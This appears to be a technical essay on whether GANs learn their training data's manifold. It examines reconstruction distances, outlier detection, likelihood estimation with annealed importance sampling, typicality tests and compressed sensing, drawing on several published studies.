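The discriminator does seem to memorise. BigGAN's discriminator recognises its training images as real, but its accuracy on unseen ImageNet photographs is close to 50%, no better than guessing. On the forum LessWrong, the writer gwern tentatively suggests why the generator does not end up copying the same images. The discriminator might learn a fuzzy region around each training image and push the generator away whenever it gets close. The generator would then keep moving between the training images without settling on one, and would learn the general structure of the data along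 the way.

This would explain why the generator manifold misses the training images, but the evidence is weak. If the discriminator pushed the generator away from training images in particular, those images should be farther from the manifold than unseen ones. Webster and colleagues found that the two distances were nearly equal, and for faces the training images were slightly closer. The effect could be too small for their test to detect, but then it could not explain errors so large that the generator produces a different bird.

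## Is a GAN's manifold closer to its own kind of image than to others?

A GAN's manifold is not always closer to its own kind of image than to others. Friedman and Weiss tested GANs with excellent scores and found that one that generates images of herons came about as close to photographs of sports cars as to those of herons, and closer still to images of a single colour. GANs that generate faces have done better, coming closer to faces than to cats, cars or paintings. The poor results are partly due to the images themselves, because a plain image is easy to reproduce whatever the GAN has learned.

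### Sorting images by distance

Suppose we had one GAN for each kind of image, and each had learned the manifold of its kind. A new photograph of a heron would then lie on or very near the heron GAN's manifold and farther from the others. Friedman and Weiss point out that distance alone would be enough to classify images and detect outliers. To classify an image, we would run inversion on every GAN and choose the kind whose GAN gives the smallest reconstruction error. To detect outliers, meaning images of a kind the GAN wasn't trained on, we would flag every image whose error exceeds some threshold.

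They ran both tests on GANs from their reconstruction experiment. For classification they used 1,000 test images from the ten categories of CIFAR-10, photographs of sports cars and blue herons from ImageNet, and 1,000 AFHQ pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 50% on ImageNet and 33% on AFHQ. For outlier detection they used single-colour images and rescaled street numbers from SVHN as the outliers. They measured distance by comparing pixels and with LPIPS, and scored outlier detection by AUROC.

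For comparison, Friedman and Weiss used a one-nearest-neighbour method, which needs no GAN. It gives each image the category of the closest training image, and flags the image as an outlier if that distance is too large. They liken this to using a GAN that has memorised its training images and can make nothing else. A GAN that had learned the manifold should do better, because its outputs would also fill the gaps between the training images. In the earlier example with ten training points on the circle, some of generator B's outputs were closer to a training point than some real points were. Measuring distance to a generator that outputs the whole circle would correctly rank the real points as closer than those outputs.

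Even with LPIPS, the GANs usually classified less accurately than the nearest-neighbour method, and most were worse than chance at detecting outliers. The outliers therefore tended to lie closer to those GANs' manifolds than images of the training kind did. The nearest-neighbour method with LPIPS always did better than chance. This comparison is the strongest evidence against the specificity claim because both methods used the same distance and the same outliers, so LPIPS alone cannot explain the GANs' poor results.

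Friedman and Weiss took a StyleGAN-XL trained on herons and searched its manifold for the closest outputs to images of herons, cars and street numbers. Many cars had the same error as herons, and the single-colour images and some street numbers had a smaller one. The tie between cars and herons resembles generator B's tie in the circle example. The reconstructions suggest what went wrong. For a sports car, the closest output kept the background but left out the car. For a street number, it kept the main colours and the positions of the digits.

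### How texture can reverse the order

A photograph consists of a smooth layout of colours plus fine texture, such as feathers or ripples. If a generator could match any smooth layout but none of the texture, the closest it could come to a photograph would be the photograph's own smooth layout, and the average squared error would be the variance of the texture. A heron photograph might have an error of 0.02, close to the 0.021 that StyleGAN-XL left on ImageNet training images, and a street number might have an error of 0.004. A plain grey image would have an error of 0. Sorting images by distance would therefore rank them by texture, and the herons would be judged the most likely outliers.

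The order stays reversed even if the generator cannot make a plain image. Suppose every output has realistic feathers and ripples with a variance of 0.02, but never in the same places as the target. The variances of two unrelated textures add, so the heron's error is 0.04. The grey image's error is 0.02, all from the generator's texture. A GAN can therefore fail completely at detecting grey images even if it never generates one.

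The same calculation applies to the pixel distance between two photographs of different herons. This may be why Friedman and Weiss report that the nearest-neighbour method beat chance in every case only when it used LPIPS.

Such a generator is plausible because the latent code is short. StyleGAN-XL's code has 64 numbers, and setting the three colour values of each patch in a four-by-five grid would take 60. A GAN does not divide up its code this way, but a code that short is unlikely to also determine the position of every feather.

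Texture explains the outlier results better than the classification results. Outlier detection compares different images with one manifold, which favours plain images. Classification compares one image with several manifolds, so the image's texture adds about the same amount to every error. Suppose the heron GAN leaves an error of 0.020 on a heron and the car GAN leaves 0.021 because its layouts fit slightly worse. An exact search would still classify the heron correctly, but if each search adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.003, the classification will be wrong about 41% of the time. The low accuracy therefore suggests that the manifolds of different categories pass at similar distances from the same photograph. Differences between the GANs' textures could also contribute, since a GAN whose images are mostly sky would leave smaller errors on everything.

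### The same bias in other generative models

Simple images are also a problem for models that give every image a probability density. Such a model should give a lower density to kinds of image it has not seen. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained two of these models, Glow and PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10 and found that they gave many simple images of unseen kinds a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

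Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity by compressing it with a lossless format such as PNG, because images with less detail compress to smaller files. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log density and compressed size was below −0.9. File size alone would therefore have detected outliers about as well as the models did. In a controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The density rose steadily, although none of these images resembled the training photographs.

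They then corrected for complexity with the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where p(x) is the density and L(x) is the compressed size in bits, with both terms divided by the number of brightness values. A higher score is more suspicious. An unfamiliar image with a high density now looks suspicious if it also compresses to almost nothing. These are some of the AUROCs for Glow:

| Outliers | Density alone | Corrected for complexity |
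|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 2.4% | 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1% | 100% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 8.3% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of outlier that Friedman and Weiss chose, single-colour images and street numbers, are among those that density alone ranks worst. The bias also depends on which collection the model learned from. In *Projection Regret*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) list an AUROC of 18.0% for the density of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, compared with 97.4% when the two collections were swapped. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that the reversal is especially pronounced when the training images are more complex than the outliers. A GAN trained on street numbers might therefore detect photographs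 of herons easily, while a GAN trained on herons fails to detect street numbers.

These results concern density rather than distance, so they apply to GAN manifolds only by analogy. The main experiment by Choi and colleagues is a closer analogy. They added noise to an image and removed it with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can do this in one step. With a moderate amount of noise, the result kept the background but replaced an unfamiliar object with one of the training kind, much as the heron GAN did. They then measured the distance between the original image and the result. In pixel distance, this was smaller for street numbers than for images from CIFAR-10, on which the model was trained. LPIPS worked much better unless the noise was very weak.

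Autoencoders behave similarly. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports that single-colour areas are the easiest to reconstruct and that the error on real photographs rises with their complexity. But complexity cannot explain every case in which a model reconstructs other images better than the kind it was trained on. *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (2024) cites a model trained on handwritten sevens that sometimes reconstructed fours better, even though a 4 is hardly simpler than a 7.

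There is indirect evidence that GANs have the same bias. Friedman and Weiss found in *How Useful is the Density Learned by GANs for Computer Vision?* that the density StyleGAN-XL assigns to CIFAR-10 images has a correlation of 0.96 with the density from a model trained only on separate patches of 8 by 8 pixels. StyleGAN-XL's density evidently depends far more on local detail than on the object in the picture.

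### A comparison at equal complexity

Two plain kinds of outlier are not enough to tell whether a GAN's manifold is close to all images or only to plain ones. A better test would pair each heron photograph with a photograph of something else that compresses to the same size, and invert both with the same search. If the herons had smaller errors within the pairs, the manifold would be specific to herons among equally complex images, and plainness would explain the reversal. If the errors were the same, differences in complexity would not be the only reason the herons had no advantage. The sports cars are the closest available comparison, because they are also photographs of an object in its surroundings. Their errors are nearly the same as the herons', which counts against specificity, but the two sets may still differ in complexity.

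Another method is to vary the complexity of the same photographs. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) made CIFAR-10 photographs plainer by averaging blocks of pixels and more complex by adding noise. They tested five normalizing flows, which are networks that can turn an image into a latent code of the same length and turn the code back into the image. The plainer a photograph became, the closer its code moved to the region of highest density. The same test on a heron GAN would show how much of the error comes from texture. If the error fell as the heron photographs became blockier, the GAN's manifold would be closer to the blocky images than to the original photographs.

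The error is harder to correct afterwards for GANs. Choi and colleagues run their procedure a second time, on its own output, and subtract the distance the image moves the second time. This removes most of the change unrelated to the object, and it raised the AUROC to 99.3% for SVHN and 77.5% for CIFAR-100. The output of GAN inversion is already on the generator manifold, so a second search would find it again with almost no error, leaving almost nothing to subtract.

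*Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (2023) offers a workable correction, which divides an image's error by the error of a reference model trained on other data and tested on the same image. For a heron photograph, the heron GAN should have a clearly smaller error than the reference model. For a single-colour image, both errors may be close to zero, which makes the ratio unreliable.

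*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), a study of memorisation in models related to diffusion, uses a third correction. It divides a reconstruction-based score by the compressed size raised to a power β, which can be estimated from the data. If this were applied to GANs with β = 1, an image that compresses to half the size of another would need half the error to count as equally close. Such corrections may not remove the whole effect. Osada and colleagues found cases where the correction by Serrà and colleagues still failed. They got better results by treating complexity as a separate variable, so that an image could be flagged for an unusual combination of complexity and density.

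### GANs that come closer to their own kind

Several experiments support the specificity claim, at least for some kinds of image:

| GAN trained on | Compared with | Codes searched | Closer to the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes (Zhu and colleagues) | Handbags and shirts | Ordinary | Shoes |
| Faces (Webster and colleagues) | Slightly distorted faces | Ordinary | Undistorted faces |
| Towers (Webster and colleagues) | Slightly distorted towers | Ordinary | Distorted towers |
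| Faces (Abdal and colleagues) | Cats, dogs, cars, paintings | W+ | Faces |
| Herons (Friedman and Weiss) | Sports cars | Ordinary | About equal |
| Herons (Friedman and Weiss) | Single-colour images | Ordinary | Single-colour images |

Complexity could account for some of the favourable results too. Webster and colleagues distorted images by warping them smoothly, replacing patches with noise and adding noise everywhere. Noise makes an image more complex, so a generator that cannot produce noise will leave a larger error whether or not it has learned anything about faces. Warping is a better test because it averages neighbouring pixels, which smooths the image slightly. Webster and colleagues conclude that their face GANs reject even images slightly outside the manifold. But for a DCGAN trained on towers, slight distortion lowered the error by 8%, which a little smoothing would explain.

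The best existing comparison at equal complexity comes from Abdal and colleagues, who rotated a face before searching for it in the GAN's latent space. The error was 0.622 for a face on its side and 0.599 for one upside down, about twice the average of 0.309 for upright faces. Rotation by a quarter or half turn moves the pixels without changing their values, so the texture stays the same and plainness cannot explain the difference. But a face shrunk to half its size had an error of only 0.225, although the GAN had learned from faces of a standard size. These tests used very few images and the expanded latent space W+, so they are only suggestive.

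The training images probably explain much of the disagreement between face GANs and the heron GAN. Abdal and colleagues moved every face into a standard position first, so the eyes and mouth were always in nearly the same place. If a GAN can produce only this layout, its images will be far from any picture of a car or an upside-down face, even if it reproduces no individual face exactly. Herons can stand anywhere in the picture, against water, reeds or sky, and a GAN that produces all these layouts can also match the surroundings of a car.

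The results also depend on which latent space is searched. Searching a larger set of codes never makes the closest match to an image worse, but it may help some images more than others, so a ranking of images found in W+ may not hold for the codes that the GAN samples. Similarly, *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019) found that searching a GAN's inner layers could reproduce real photographs that no ordinary code gave. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) instead restricts the codes to the region that corresponds to the training images, and reconstructs images poorly if they differ greatly from the training images. The restriction itself produces some of this apparent specificity, and the method also loses earrings and the lettering on a hat from real portraits.

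The choice of outlier may matter most. Single-colour images have none of the detail found in images of cats, cars and paintings. A face GAN's manifold could be closer to faces than to paintings and still be closest to a grey square.

### How can a GAN pass near cars and never draw one?

Friedman and Weiss note that a GAN trained on ships generates only ships, even though its manifold is almost as close to other kinds of image as to real images of ships. This is possible because the manifold is far from both. When errors are as large as StyleGAN-XL's on ImageNet, the closest output to a car can be an ordinary picture of a heron with a similar background.

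The single-colour images are more puzzling, since some GANs reproduce them almost exactly. Codes for these images must exist, but they can be so improbable that nobody ever draws one by chance. Suppose a plain output requires each of 64 latent numbers to fall in a particular half of its range. The probability is 1 in 2⁶⁴, so at a billion images a second, it would take about 580 years on average to generate one. The image's distance to the manifold would still be zero, because it depends only on whether a suitable code exists.

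*Out-of-Sample Testing for GANs* (2019) gives the example of a generator that turns one random number between 0 and 1 into a point on a curve. Two test points can both lie almost on the curve while one is much more probable, because the output changes more slowly with the input near that point, so more outputs fall there. The curve also continues for inputs below 0 and above 1, which ordinary sampling never uses. A search that includes these inputs can find a close match that the GAN would never generate.

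Autoencoders have a similar weakness. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that they can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from all their training data. For example, an autoencoder that has learned a straight line from points on a short stretch of it may reproduce points anywhere on the line.

Abdal and colleagues also found that codes for other kinds of image were, on average, farther from the code of the average face than those for faces. The average distance was 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 105 for paintings. Even where the expanded space contains a good copy of a car, its code is far from the codes that produce faces.

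## Does a GAN assign high probability to real images?

By the usual measure, strong GANs assign real images a much lower probability density than other generative models do, and often a lower density than the same GANs assign to images of street numbers or plain colours. But researchers have to add artificial noise to the generator's output to calculate this density, so it depends mostly on how closely the GAN can reproduce each image. The low densities are therefore further evidence against the coverage claim, but only weak evidence about how a GAN spreads probability along its manifold.

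### Why a thin manifold has no ordinary density

The density at a point is the probability of a small region around it divided by the region's size, as the region shrinks. In the circle example, a perfect generator spreads its probability evenly along a circle of length 2π, so a small square of side h centred on a point of the circle contains about h/(2π) of the probability. The square's area is h², so the ratio is about 1/(2πh), which is roughly 16 for h = 0.01 and 16,000 for h = 0.00001, and grows without limit as h shrinks. At a point off the circle, a small enough square contains no probability, so the density is 0. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* that GANs have this problem in general, because the density of any image can be either infinite or exactly zero.

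Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that one can still define a density along the manifold by measuring probability per unit of length or area on it. This density doesn't help with real photographs, since nearly all of them lie off the generator manifold.

The standard solution is *observation noise*. We pretend that the GAN adds a random error to every brightness value of its output, drawn from a Gaussian with variance σ². Every possible image then has some density:

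p(x) = ∫ N(x; G(z), σ²I) p(z) dz

N(x; G(z), σ²I) is the density of getting x by adding noise to the output G(z), and the integral averages it over all codes. On the circle, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives points on the circle a density of 0.64 and points at radius 1.2 a density of 0.08. The density also reveals the imbalance in generator C, which puts 90% of its probability on a quarter of the circle. Real points in that quarter have 27 times the density of real points elsewhere, although all of them lie exactly on C's manifold.

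The density depends heavily on σ. Halving σ roughly doubles the density per brightness value for an image on the manifold, while the density of an image off the manifold eventually falls towards zero as σ shrinks. Friedman and Weiss set σ² to the GAN's average squared reconstruction error on training images, the value that makes those images most probable. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, σ² is 0.018, so the noise typically changes each value by 13% of the brightness range. This is 13 times the sensor noise assumed earlier and would make an image look very grainy, though Friedman and Weiss call it small compared with the image itself.

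### Annealed importance sampling

Nobody can calculate the integral exactly. The simplest estimate averages N(x; G(z), σ²I) over random codes z, but nearly all of the integral comes from a few codes that random draws almost never include. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so with σ² = 0.018, an output with an average squared error of 0.018 contributes e¹⁵³⁶ times as much as one with an error of 0.036.

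Researchers still used this average for years, calling it a Parzen window or kernel density estimate. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed that the method can fail badly. On handwritten digits, it gave real images a score of 243 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and a simple clustering model 313, so the model appeared better than the true distribution.

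Wu and colleagues instead used *annealed importance sampling*, which leads codes to the right region gradually. Let F(z) stand for N(x; G(z), σ²I). The procedure for one image x is:

1. Draw a random code z from the GAN's usual distribution and give it a weight w of 1.
2. Choose a series of exponents β that rises from 0 to 1. Each β defines a distribution over codes proportional to p(z)F(z)^β. At β = 0 this is the GAN's usual distribution, and as β rises it increasingly favours codes whose outputs resemble x.
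3. Raise β to the next value, β′, and multiply w by F(z)^(β′ − β).
4. Move the code randomly, in a way that keeps to the distribution for β′. Return to step 3 until β reaches 1.
5. Repeat the whole process with new starting codes and average the final weights.

Suppose β takes only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the first code has F(z) = 0.0001. The weight becomes 0.0001^0.5, or 0.01. The code then moves to a point where F(z) = 0.04, and the weight becomes 0.01 × 0.04^0.5, or 0.002. Real runs use hundreds or thousands of values of β. They move the code with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient to propose a distant code and then accepts or rejects it at random.

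The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), but its logarithm is on average too low. A large overestimate is unlikely, since the chance of exceeding the true log-density by b nats is less than e⁻ᵇ. To check how far the estimates fell short, Wu and colleagues generated test images from the model itself, so they knew a correct code for each. Running the procedure backwards from that code gives an estimate that tends to be too high. The two estimates differed by less than about 2 nats for five of their six models and by about 10 for the largest GAN. This check works only on generated images, so the error on real ones could be larger.

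### First results on handwritten digits

Wu and colleagues trained GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs) with the same generator architectures on MNIST. With 50 latent dimensions, the GAN's average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the density) on test images was 627 nats, compared with 991 for the VAE. The GAN's average on training images was only slightly higher, at 648 nats, so it had not simply memorised the training set.

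The GAN generated digits in the wrong proportions. Of 100 images, 37 were ones and only one was a two. But this hardly affects the likelihood. If a GAN makes a digit ten times too rarely, the log-likelihood of each image of that digit falls by only log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the gap between the two models was 364 nats. Wu and colleagues then looked at the images each model produced from the codes that annealed importance sampling had found for real digits. The VAE's images matched the real digits almost perfectly, but the GAN failed to reproduce some of them, even some from the training set.

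The comparison may be unfair, because VAEs are trained with the noise and GANs are not. To test this, Wu and colleagues chose the best σ for each image separately, which gives an upper limit on the score for a broad family of noise distributions. This raised the GAN's score by 79 nats on validation images, too little to close the gap. But that family treats all pixels alike, and the choice of noise can affect the score more than the choice of model. A VAE whose noise could differ between pixels reached at least 2,200 nats, partly because it could learn that pixels at the edge of a digit image are nearly always black.

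### The likelihoods of modern GANs

Friedman and Weiss applied the method to GANs that make realistic photographs. To save computing time, they used 500 steps and 4 chains per image, while Wu and colleagues had used 10,000 steps and 16 chains. On CIFAR-10, Friedman and Weiss found that most estimates had stopped changing by 500 steps.

These are the average log-likelihoods on unseen images, in bits per brightness value:

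| Model | Type | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | AFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | −7.27 | −7.29 | |
| BigGAN | GAN | −6.68 | −7.59 | |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | | | −7.75 |
| Glow | Normalizing flow | −3.35 | −3.81 | |
| DDPM++ | Diffusion | −2.99 | | |
| VDM | Diffusion | | −3.4 | |

Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better. Ordinary images store each brightness value as one of 256 levels. For these images, Theis and colleagues explain that the score without its minus sign is an upper limit on the average number of bits per value that a lossless compression program based on the model would need. A model that used no information about images and treated all 256 levels as equally likely would score −8. StyleGAN-XL scores only slightly better than that on CIFAR-10, although its FID of 1.88 is better than the 2.92 of DDPM++.

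### How much of the likelihood is reconstruction error?

A calculation that Friedman and Weiss do not make shows where these low scores come from. Suppose the GAN's closest output to an image has an average squared error of s, and ignore how rare the matching codes are. With brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1, the score per value is about

−8 − ½ log₂(2πσ²) − 0.72 s/σ²

The −8 converts the density to the original scale of 256 levels, and 0.72 is 1/(2 ln 2). Friedman and Weiss set σ² to the average s on training images, so for a typical image the two are equal. The formula then becomes −8 − ½ log₂(2πeσ²), where e is 2.718. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, with σ² = 0.018, the result is −7.15, close to the reported −7.27. The same calculation for all five GANs gives:

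| GAN | Images | σ² | Calculated from the error | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR-10 | 0.018 | −7.15 | −7.27 |
| BigGAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | −6.56 | −6.68 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 0.021 | −7.26 | −7.29 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 0.012 | −6.86 | −7.59 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | AFHQ | 0.019 | −7.19 | −7.75 |

For the first three, the reconstruction error accounts for nearly the whole score. The match is poorer for BigGAN on ImageNet and for StyleGAN2-ADA. Larger errors on unseen images than on training images could explain the gap, but they would have to be about twice as large for BigGAN and 1.8 times as large for StyleGAN2-ADA. The 500 steps may also have been too few for these two GANs, in which case the true likelihoods would be higher than the reported ones. Friedman and Weiss report their check on the number of steps only for CIFAR-10.

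The remaining 0.12 bits per value for StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10 may arise because the matching codes are rare. Over 3,072 values, this adds up to about 370 bits, or 6 bits for each of its 64 latent numbers, as if each had to fall within about a sixtieth of its range. The difference could also arise if the error were 17% larger on unseen images than on training images.

An image's density also depends on how much of the manifold passes near it. This effect was easy to see in the circle example, but with thousands of pixels, distance matters far more. If one CIFAR-10 image has a squared error 10% above the average and another has an average error, the extra error lowers the first image's log density by about 220 bits relative to the second. To make up for that, the GAN would have to put about 2²²⁰ times as much probability near the first image.

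The noise also limits how high a GAN can score. With σ² = 0.018, no image can score above −6.43, not even one that the GAN generated. A smaller σ² would raise that limit but lower the average score of real images, because their errors would then be too large relative to the noise. To match Glow's −3.35 with the best choice of σ², a GAN would have to reproduce real images with a typical error of about 1% instead of 13%.

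### Street numbers and plain images

Friedman and Weiss found that a StyleGAN-XL trained on herons gave higher density to single-colour images and to street numbers from SVHN than to new photographs of herons. Among the photographs of herons and sports cars, it gave higher density to those with large flat areas and low contrast. The density fell as variation within 8-by-8-pixel patches rose.

The density depends mostly on the reconstruction error, so these results largely repeat the earlier ones on distance, and image complexity can explain much of them in the same way. In *How Useful is the Density Learned by GANs for Computer Vision?*, Friedman and Weiss tried more GANs and found that density was worse than chance at detecting outliers for every one. Noise based on a more perceptual distance gave similar results. Better image quality didn't help either. The correlation with their simple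 model of separate patches was 0.80 for an early Wasserstein GAN with an FID of 107.7, and 0.96 for StyleGAN-XL. StyleGAN-XL and the patch model assigned the highest density to the same 20 test images.

As the earlier results for Glow and PixelCNN++ showed, this preference is not specific to GANs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models whose densities need no such noise on the output, leaving GANs out because evaluating their likelihood was an open problem. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave these average scores:

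| Test images | Score, bits per value |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unseen | −3.46 |
| SVHN street numbers | −2.39 |
| A single colour | −0.59 |

Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that street-number images have about the same average brightness values as CIFAR-10 images, but 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A single Gaussian shows how lower variance can raise likelihood. If the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, a perfect model gives them an average log-density of −1.42 nats. Other data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 get −1.04, because they stay closer to the peak. Over 3,072 independent values, the other data's average log-density would be more than 1,100 nats higher, even though the model is perfect. For real images the explanation is only approximate,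 and Nalisnick and colleagues derived it for a restricted version of Glow. But it correctly predicts that making images greyer raises their likelihood.

A GAN that assigns higher likelihood to street numbers than to herons could therefore have learned its training distribution well. The low average likelihoods are stronger evidence of a poor fit. Glow also assigns higher likelihood to street numbers, but its average log-likelihood for real CIFAR-10 images is nearly 4 bits per value higher than StyleGAN-XL's.

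### Are the training images typical?

The images with the highest density may be ones that a model almost never produces. Suppose a model adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to each of the 3,072 values of a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the model's samples are nearly always at a distance of about 55 (√3072) from it, because far more of the space is at that distance than close to grey.

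The *typical set* takes this into account. It consists of the sets of N images whose average log-density is close to what the model expects for its own samples:

|(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ) + H| ≤ ε

H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's samples, and ε is a tolerance. When N is large, a set of samples from the model almost always falls inside the typical set. Images can fall outside it because their density is too low or too high, so the test can detect plain images that a simple density threshold would accept.

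Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this into a test for outliers in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of street-number images and every group of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 groups. It failed with a Glow model trained on faces, which gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same densities as faces.

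Friedman and Weiss used the test to check whether a GAN's training images are typical of the GAN. They generated images, estimated the log-density of each, and took the average as −H. They chose ε so that 95% of groups of 50 generated images would pass. The training images fell outside the typical set for every GAN, and images of street numbers were sometimes closer to it than the training images. They consider this stronger evidence than a low density, because training images should be typical of any model that has learned their distribution.

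#### Did the generated images include the noise?

The result depends on whether Friedman and Weiss added noise to the GAN's images before calculating their densities. The density p(x) belongs to the model with observation noise, so a true sample from that model is a generated image with noise added. Friedman and Weiss describe generating images from the GAN but do not say whether they added noise.

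If no noise was added to the generated images, the test was biased. A noisy sample has a squared error of about σ², while a noise-free image has an error of about 0. By the formula above, the noise-free image scores 0.72 bits per value higher, whatever the value of σ². For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, noise-free images would score about −6.4 and noisy samples about −7.15. Training images would also score about −7.15, because σ² is their average error. The missing noise alone could therefore put the training images outside the typical set.

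One result suggests that the generated images were scored without noise. Street numbers generally had higher densities than the training images, so they could be closer to the typical set only if the generated images also had higher densities than the training images. We would expect this from generated images without noise. With noise, their average density should be close to that of the training images.

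If they did add noise, the two averages would nearly match by design, and the outcome would depend on smaller differences, such as how rare the matching codes are. Comparing the whole range of densities would be more informative. The noise in a CIFAR-10 image has nearly the same strength every time, so the squared errors of noisy samples would vary by only about 2.6%. The errors of real photographs should vary far more, because some photographs are nearly flat and others are full of detail. But that difference would mainly show that the same amount of noise does not suit every photograph.

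### Good images with a poor likelihood

Theis and colleagues show that a model can make excellent images and still have a very low likelihood. One of their example models stores the training images and adds noise too weak to see. Its samples look real, but an unseen photograph is so far from every stored image that the model assigns it an extremely low density.

A model can also score well when almost all its images are worthless. Suppose a model uses Glow for 1% of its images and outputs random pixels for the other 99%. Its density is at least 1% of Glow's everywhere, so each image's log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than under Glow. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.002 bits per value. The model would score about −3.35 bits per value, nearly 4 bits better than StyleGAN-XL. If StyleGAN-XL replaced the random pixels, the score would be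 at least as good, and 99% of the images would look like StyleGAN-XL's.

A GAN's low likelihood is therefore no reason to doubt the quality of its images. It does count against coverage, since it means the GAN puts too little probability near some or all of the real images. The example also shows that likelihood depends little on frequencies, since a model can make every real kind of image a hundred times too rarely and its log-likelihood will hardly fall. The near-duplicates that Arora and Zhang found in GAN samples and the object counts of Bau and colleagues are more direct evidence on the density claim.

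Adversarial training may itself favour good samples over a high likelihood. Theis and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to data from several clusters. When they maximised the likelihood, the Gaussian spread over all the data and much of the empty space between clusters. When they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the original GAN approximately does, it fitted one cluster well and missed the rest. If a generator cannot match the data exactly, we should therefore expect GAN training to give it a lower likelihood than maximum-likelihood training would.

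*Flow-GAN* (2017) provides evidence that the added noise is not the only reason for the low scores. It adversarially trains a generator with an exact density, so the likelihood does not depend on an assumed noise model. Training still produced "poor log-likelihoods and great samples", and the generator had not memorised the data.

### Densities depend on how images are stored

Even a perfect density does not determine which images are unusual. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that densities change when we store the same data in a different way. If an invertible function f converts each image x into f(x), the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f expands volume around x.

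Suppose a one-pixel image has brightness x between 0 and 1, with a density of 0.5 at x = 0.1 and 1.5 at x = 0.9, so the density is three times as high for the brighter image. Storing x² instead of x stretches the scale around each x by a factor of 2x, so the densities become 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 1.5/1.8 = 0.83. The density is now three times as high for the darker image, although the images and their probabilities have not changed.

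Le Lan and Dinh prove that one can reverse the order of any chosen images in this way. Under weak assumptions, one can even convert the data so that the density is the same everywhere, and every set of images then passes the typicality test. They conclude that detecting outliers by density relies on unstated assumptions about the right way to represent the data.

This weakens the comparison between herons and street numbers, because which of them has the higher density under a GAN could change with how we store brightness. It would not invalidate a GAN's failure on a properly conducted typicality test, because if a model had learned the data distribution exactly, real images and the model's samples would have the same average log-density however we stored them. A real difference between those averages would still prove that the distributions differ, although for GANs it could come from the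 added noise.

Comparisons between models on the same image are also valid, because changing how we store the pixels divides that image's density by the same factor under every model. StyleGAN-XL's deficit relative to Glow therefore doesn't depend on that choice. Storage also doesn't affect the result when we classify an image by choosing the category whose GAN gives it the highest density. Friedman and Weiss found that StyleGAN-XL gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same density whether they set it to generate frogs or dogs. Across the GANs they tested, classifying by density was about as accurate as copying the category of the training image with the most similar pixels.

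## Which uses of GANs rely on the claim, and how do they fare?

GANs do well in uses that need only realistic images. They do worse at recovering one particular image, because the generator manifold usually doesn't contain it. They detect abnormal images fairly well in some kinds of medical scan and fail in others.

### What each use needs

Generating new images and editing generated ones require the sample claim to be roughly true, which it is for good GANs if we allow errors too small to see. Data augmentation, which adds generated images to another network's training set, requires this too. It also works better if the density claim is true, because any kind of image the GAN makes too often will be too common in the enlarged set.

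Recovering an image from partial measurements depends on the coverage claim, because searching the generator manifold can return only images on it. Anomaly detection depends on both coverage, which keeps reconstruction errors small for normal images, and specificity, which makes them larger for abnormal ones. Friedman and Weiss point out that researchers have relied on the manifold assumption even where a wrong model carries serious risks, such as sharpening MRI scans, detecting cancer and building simulations for self-driving cars.

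### Recovering an image from few measurements

A scanner often records fewer numbers than the image has pixel values. *Compressed sensing* tries to recover the whole image from such measurements:

y = Ax + η

Here x is the true image, y is the list of measurements and η is the noise in them. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the matrix A holds the weights. Infinitely many images fit the same measurements, so the method has to assume something about x. Lasso, a standard method, assumes that x consists of only a few simple components, such as waves of brightness. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assumed instead that x lies near the generator manifold. They search for the code z that minimises

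‖AG(z) − y‖²

with a small penalty for improbable codes. In the circle example, suppose we measure only the first pixel and get 0.6. The second pixel could have any value, but only 0.8 and −0.8 put the image on the circle, so knowing the manifold leaves just two candidates.

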